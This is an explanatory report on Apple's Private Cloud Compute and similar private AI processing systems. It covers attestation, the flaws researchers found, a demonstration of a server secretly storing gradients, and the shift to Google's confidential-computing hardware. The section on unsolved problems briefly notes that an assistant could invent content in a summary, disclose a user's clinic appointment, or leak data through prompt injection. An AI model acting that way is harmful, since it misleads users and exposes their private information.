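Encrypting each request for only a few nodes limits the damage from a break-in. In a hypothetical system of 10,000 nodes where only 50 can decrypt each request, someone who controlled one node could decrypt at most 0.5% of requests. The attacker also couldn't target a particular user's requests, because the load balancer has no information that identifies the user.

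In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations. A system like Apple's would have had little to preserve. A court might still order Apple to start keeping requests, but Apple would have to change the software and list the new release in the public log before any device sent it data.

### What researchers have been able to check

Apple promises to publish the software for each release within 90 days of adding it to the log. A release could handle requests for almost three months before outsiders can examine it. Because the log entry is permanent, though, Apple could not later deny approving the release. Researchers can use the tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* to run a release on a Mac, modify it and look for flaws.

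Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security firm Sentry, used these tools to find a serious flaw in the software that prepares a node at startup. An attacker could use the flaw to write files with full administrative rights and redirect the node's telemetry (data about its operation) to an outside server, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Apple paid him a $150,000 reward (Amir, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, 2026). The discovery is good evidence that outside inspection works. But a node running the flawed release would have passed the device's check, because Apple had approved that release.

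Dittmar and colleagues studied the system by reverse-engineering the software on Apple devices. The devices used the published protocol, but the servers did not enforce all of its rules. The researchers could use a "single-use" token two to five times. The servers also accepted a second kind of token, which proves a device's eligibility, after the researchers erased its signature. Apple's published source code contains a check for that signature, but the check did not seem to be active.

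Dittmar and colleagues also found that a number attached to the single-use tokens could reveal which requests came from the same device. Only the node receives everything needed to link them, so outsiders could not easily exploit this. None of these faults exposed the text of a request, but the inactive check suggests that reading the source code is not enough to know how the live system behaves. Apple publishes only part of that code, and researchers can't build the finished programs from it to confirm that the two match. The team reported the faults to Apple, which clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

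The researchers also repeated selected questions over about three months and got the same answers, as they expected from a system that keeps no user data. This is weak evidence that the system stores nothing, though, since a server could save every request without letting it affect later replies.

Even a perfect attestation only identifies the software, not what it does with the data. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) demonstrated this with two small servers that resized photographs. One kept nothing, while the other also used each photograph for a step of model training and secretly stored part of the result, called a gradient. The researchers put both programs on the approved list, and both passed every check and returned identical pictures for all 27 test photographs.

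The stored gradient was enough to recover a small copy of each photograph, 64 pixels by 64. For one unit in the first layer of the network they used,

weight gradient = bias gradient × photograph

where the bias gradient is a single number. The server stored both gradients, so dividing the first by the second gave back the picture almost perfectly. The hidden copy took up about 48 kilobytes.

The researchers ran the experiment on their own machines and do not claim that Apple keeps any photographs. The experiment also left out an important part of Apple's defense, which is that outside experts can inspect an approved release and might notice code that saves gradients. Apple's nodes also lose their stored data when they restart. But these safeguards work only if someone examines each release closely enough, and Husain and Nguyen point out that a model's weights are much harder to interpret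 than ordinary code. They recommend that Apple block permanent storage and outgoing connections wherever a task doesn't need them, and let independent reviewers verify this.

Apple commissioned an independent audit of its controls over provisioning, the process of preparing servers and certifying them for use. Apple's 2024 post describes parts of this process, such as taking detailed images of a server's components before sealing it and having an outside observer monitor the later checks. Such an audit can make it less likely that someone has tampered with a server, but it can't establish that the software deletes every request.

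### The move to Google's data centers

Apple built its newest models with technology from Google's Gemini. The most demanding requests, such as those that need complex reasoning or several tools, can now run on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, keeps the five requirements unchanged. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust.

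Apple designed the chips in its own servers, whereas the new ones rely on confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a program is using it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how two of the parts work together. Intel's TDX technology runs the software in a virtual machine, a computer simulated inside another computer, and encrypts its memory so that the host system can't read it. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends this protection to the graphics chip that runs the model and encrypts its connection to the Intel processor. Google's Titan chip helps verify the physical machine and its startup process.

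This protection doesn't have to slow an assistant much. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the encrypted connection adds less than 7% overhead for a small model and almost none for a larger one.

Ordinary confidential computing treats the host as untrusted and tries to block its access. Apple did not want to rely on that alone, because a host that can't read the memory might still learn something from patterns in how a program uses the machine. The attestations therefore cover the host as well as the virtual machine, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google developed open-source host software for this purpose, which outsiders can inspect.

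Users now also depend on chips and low-level software from Intel, NVIDIA and Google, and on Google's guards, so Converge Digest's conclusion that the expansion "does not transfer trust to Google Cloud" is true only of the decision about which software may run. In 2025, researchers revealed two attacks on confidential computing, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both use a device placed between a computer's memory and its socket, which is why physical security matters. The affected processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, and an attacker can exploit this regularity to extract secrets. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail can obtain a key that Intel's system uses to certify attestations. With such a key, an attacker might make an unsafe machine look genuine.

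Both attacks require physical access to the machine. A guarded data center protects well against outsiders, but less well against a dishonest employee or the operator itself. Apple has added two safeguards. The first is a cryptographically protected ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the system. Entries can be added but not changed or removed, which should make it harder to slip in an extra machine. Apple also requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. A root of trust is the chip or key that all the other checks rely on, so a key stolen from one vendor should not be enough to fake an attestation.

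If each root had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing in the same year would be 1 in 10,000. The real benefit is probably smaller, because someone who can open a machine and attack one chip may be able to attack the other too.

Apple also began asking users for permission before an AI feature sends data to Google Cloud, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026). Users can refuse, though few could judge how well the hardware protects their data.

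### What Apple had still to deliver

The Google part of the system did not start with all of its protections. Apple planned to add the rest gradually during the summer preview and did not list which ones were missing. Siri AI reached the public in September, but Apple does not seem to have announced by early December 2026 that all the protections were in place. It may have finished the work without announcing it.

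Apple also promised to publish all the software for the Google servers, provide research tools, give researchers access to live nodes in a special research mode and update its security guide later in the year. There is no clear public evidence that it has done all of this. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) documents a large update to the guide on July 7 and another change on August 14. The July table of contents, which ConductAtlas reproduces, has no chapter on Google Cloud. Dittmar and colleagues finished their tests before the expansion, so their results provide little evidence about the new servers.

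The July contents list an agent for longer conversations that keeps "bounded cross-request state", a limited amount of information carried from one request to the next. An assistant needs this to understand "move it to Thursday" after a question about a dentist appointment. Keeping this information need not break Apple's promise if it is deleted when the conversation ends, but it makes deletion more complicated than in a system that deletes each request immediately.

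### Problems that private processing leaves unsolved

Private Cloud Compute is meant to control who can read a request, but it can't make the answer correct. If the model summarizes a landlord's message and adds a rent increase that the message doesn't mention, attestation can confirm that approved software produced the summary, but the summary is still wrong.

The protection also doesn't control what the assistant does with the reply. Siri AI could still tell the librarian's manager about her clinic appointment in an ordinary message, which no server check would stop. Prompt injection remains possible because an assistant can meet Willison's three conditions for a leak no matter how well Apple protects the server.

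Once data goes to another company's service, that company's rules apply to its copy. A restaurant's booking system needs a name and a time, and an outside chatbot needs the user's question. Apple's guide lists one partial remedy, private information retrieval, which lets a server look up a record elsewhere without revealing which one. Apple uses it to identify things in pictures. The technique wouldn't work for a restaurant booking, because the restaurant can't hold a table without knowing when the customer is coming.

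### Other ways to keep a request private

The simplest alternative is to run the model on the user's own device. In tests by Dittmar and colleagues, Apple devices could proofread, rewrite text and generate images by themselves, but sent requests for summaries and suggested email replies to the servers. Dittmar and colleagues also claim that all of a user's emails go to the servers once Apple Intelligence is on. This appears overstated, since their table lists automatic email previews as running on the device.

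The device automatically routed each request to a local or server model without telling the user, and no setting restricted it to local models. Users can test whether a feature works locally by turning on airplane mode. If it still works, the model is on the device, although an app could send a copy of the request when the connection returns. Local processing has no server costs, but it needs a fairly powerful device and uses its battery. Phones also can't run the largest models, so some tasks will have worse results or fail.

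Apple's server model was not especially strong either. Dittmar and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led it by 16.7% to 22.8% on a standard multiple-choice test. However, they tested an older Apple model, and they attribute part of the gap to the privacy-first design. Apple does lose one source of improvement by not training on users' requests. But the small overhead of confidential computing and Apple's later use of Gemini technology suggest that private processing doesn't by itself require a weak model.

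Google's own system, Private AI Compute, runs on its TPU chips. Google says that only attested software can run on the trusted nodes and that administrators cannot access the work in progress. The security firm NCC Group (2025) planned at least 85 person-days for its review, which included the architecture, the encryption and the relay that hides users' IP addresses. The review provides useful outside scrutiny, but it covers only the version NCC Group examined, and Google has continued to develop the system.

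In September 2026, Google DeepMind announced a persistent memory layer in *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, describes it as planned and meant to give assistants continuity across a person's devices. Someone could then mention an allergy on a phone and not have to repeat it on a laptop. But the server has to keep that information, so users depend on the protection of the stored data and its keys for as long as the data exists, not just for the seconds it takes to answer a request.

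Meta announced a similar system, Private Processing, for WhatsApp in 2025. WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so Meta could not summarize them on ordinary servers without gaining access to their contents. Like Apple's system, Private Processing combines attested servers with anonymous credentials and an outside relay.

A business can instead sign a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider promises not to store its requests after answering them. The business can then use the provider's strongest models without special hardware. OpenAI said that the 2025 preservation order did not affect API customers with such an agreement. However, the provider's servers still process readable text, and the customer usually can't verify that nothing was saved. Providers offer these agreements mainly to organizations, so the librarian probably couldn't get one for her personal account.

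| Option | Capability | Main cost | What the user can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the device | Limited by the device | A recent device, battery use | That a feature works without a connection |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Larger models | A supported Apple device; Apple pays for the servers | The device checks the software; experts can inspect published releases |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Large models, with lasting memory planned | Special servers, which Google pays for | Attestation and outside reviews |
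| Meta's Private Processing | Selected WhatsApp features | Special servers, which Meta pays for | Attestation and outside reviews |
| Zero-retention agreement | The provider's ordinary models | Usually a business contract | Very little beyond the contract and any audits |

A contract has one advantage over attestation, since a customer can sue if the provider breaks it. Customers can also use both. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists several companies that already sell access to models on confidential hardware, and a clinic that bought such a service could still insist on a promise to delete its patients' data.
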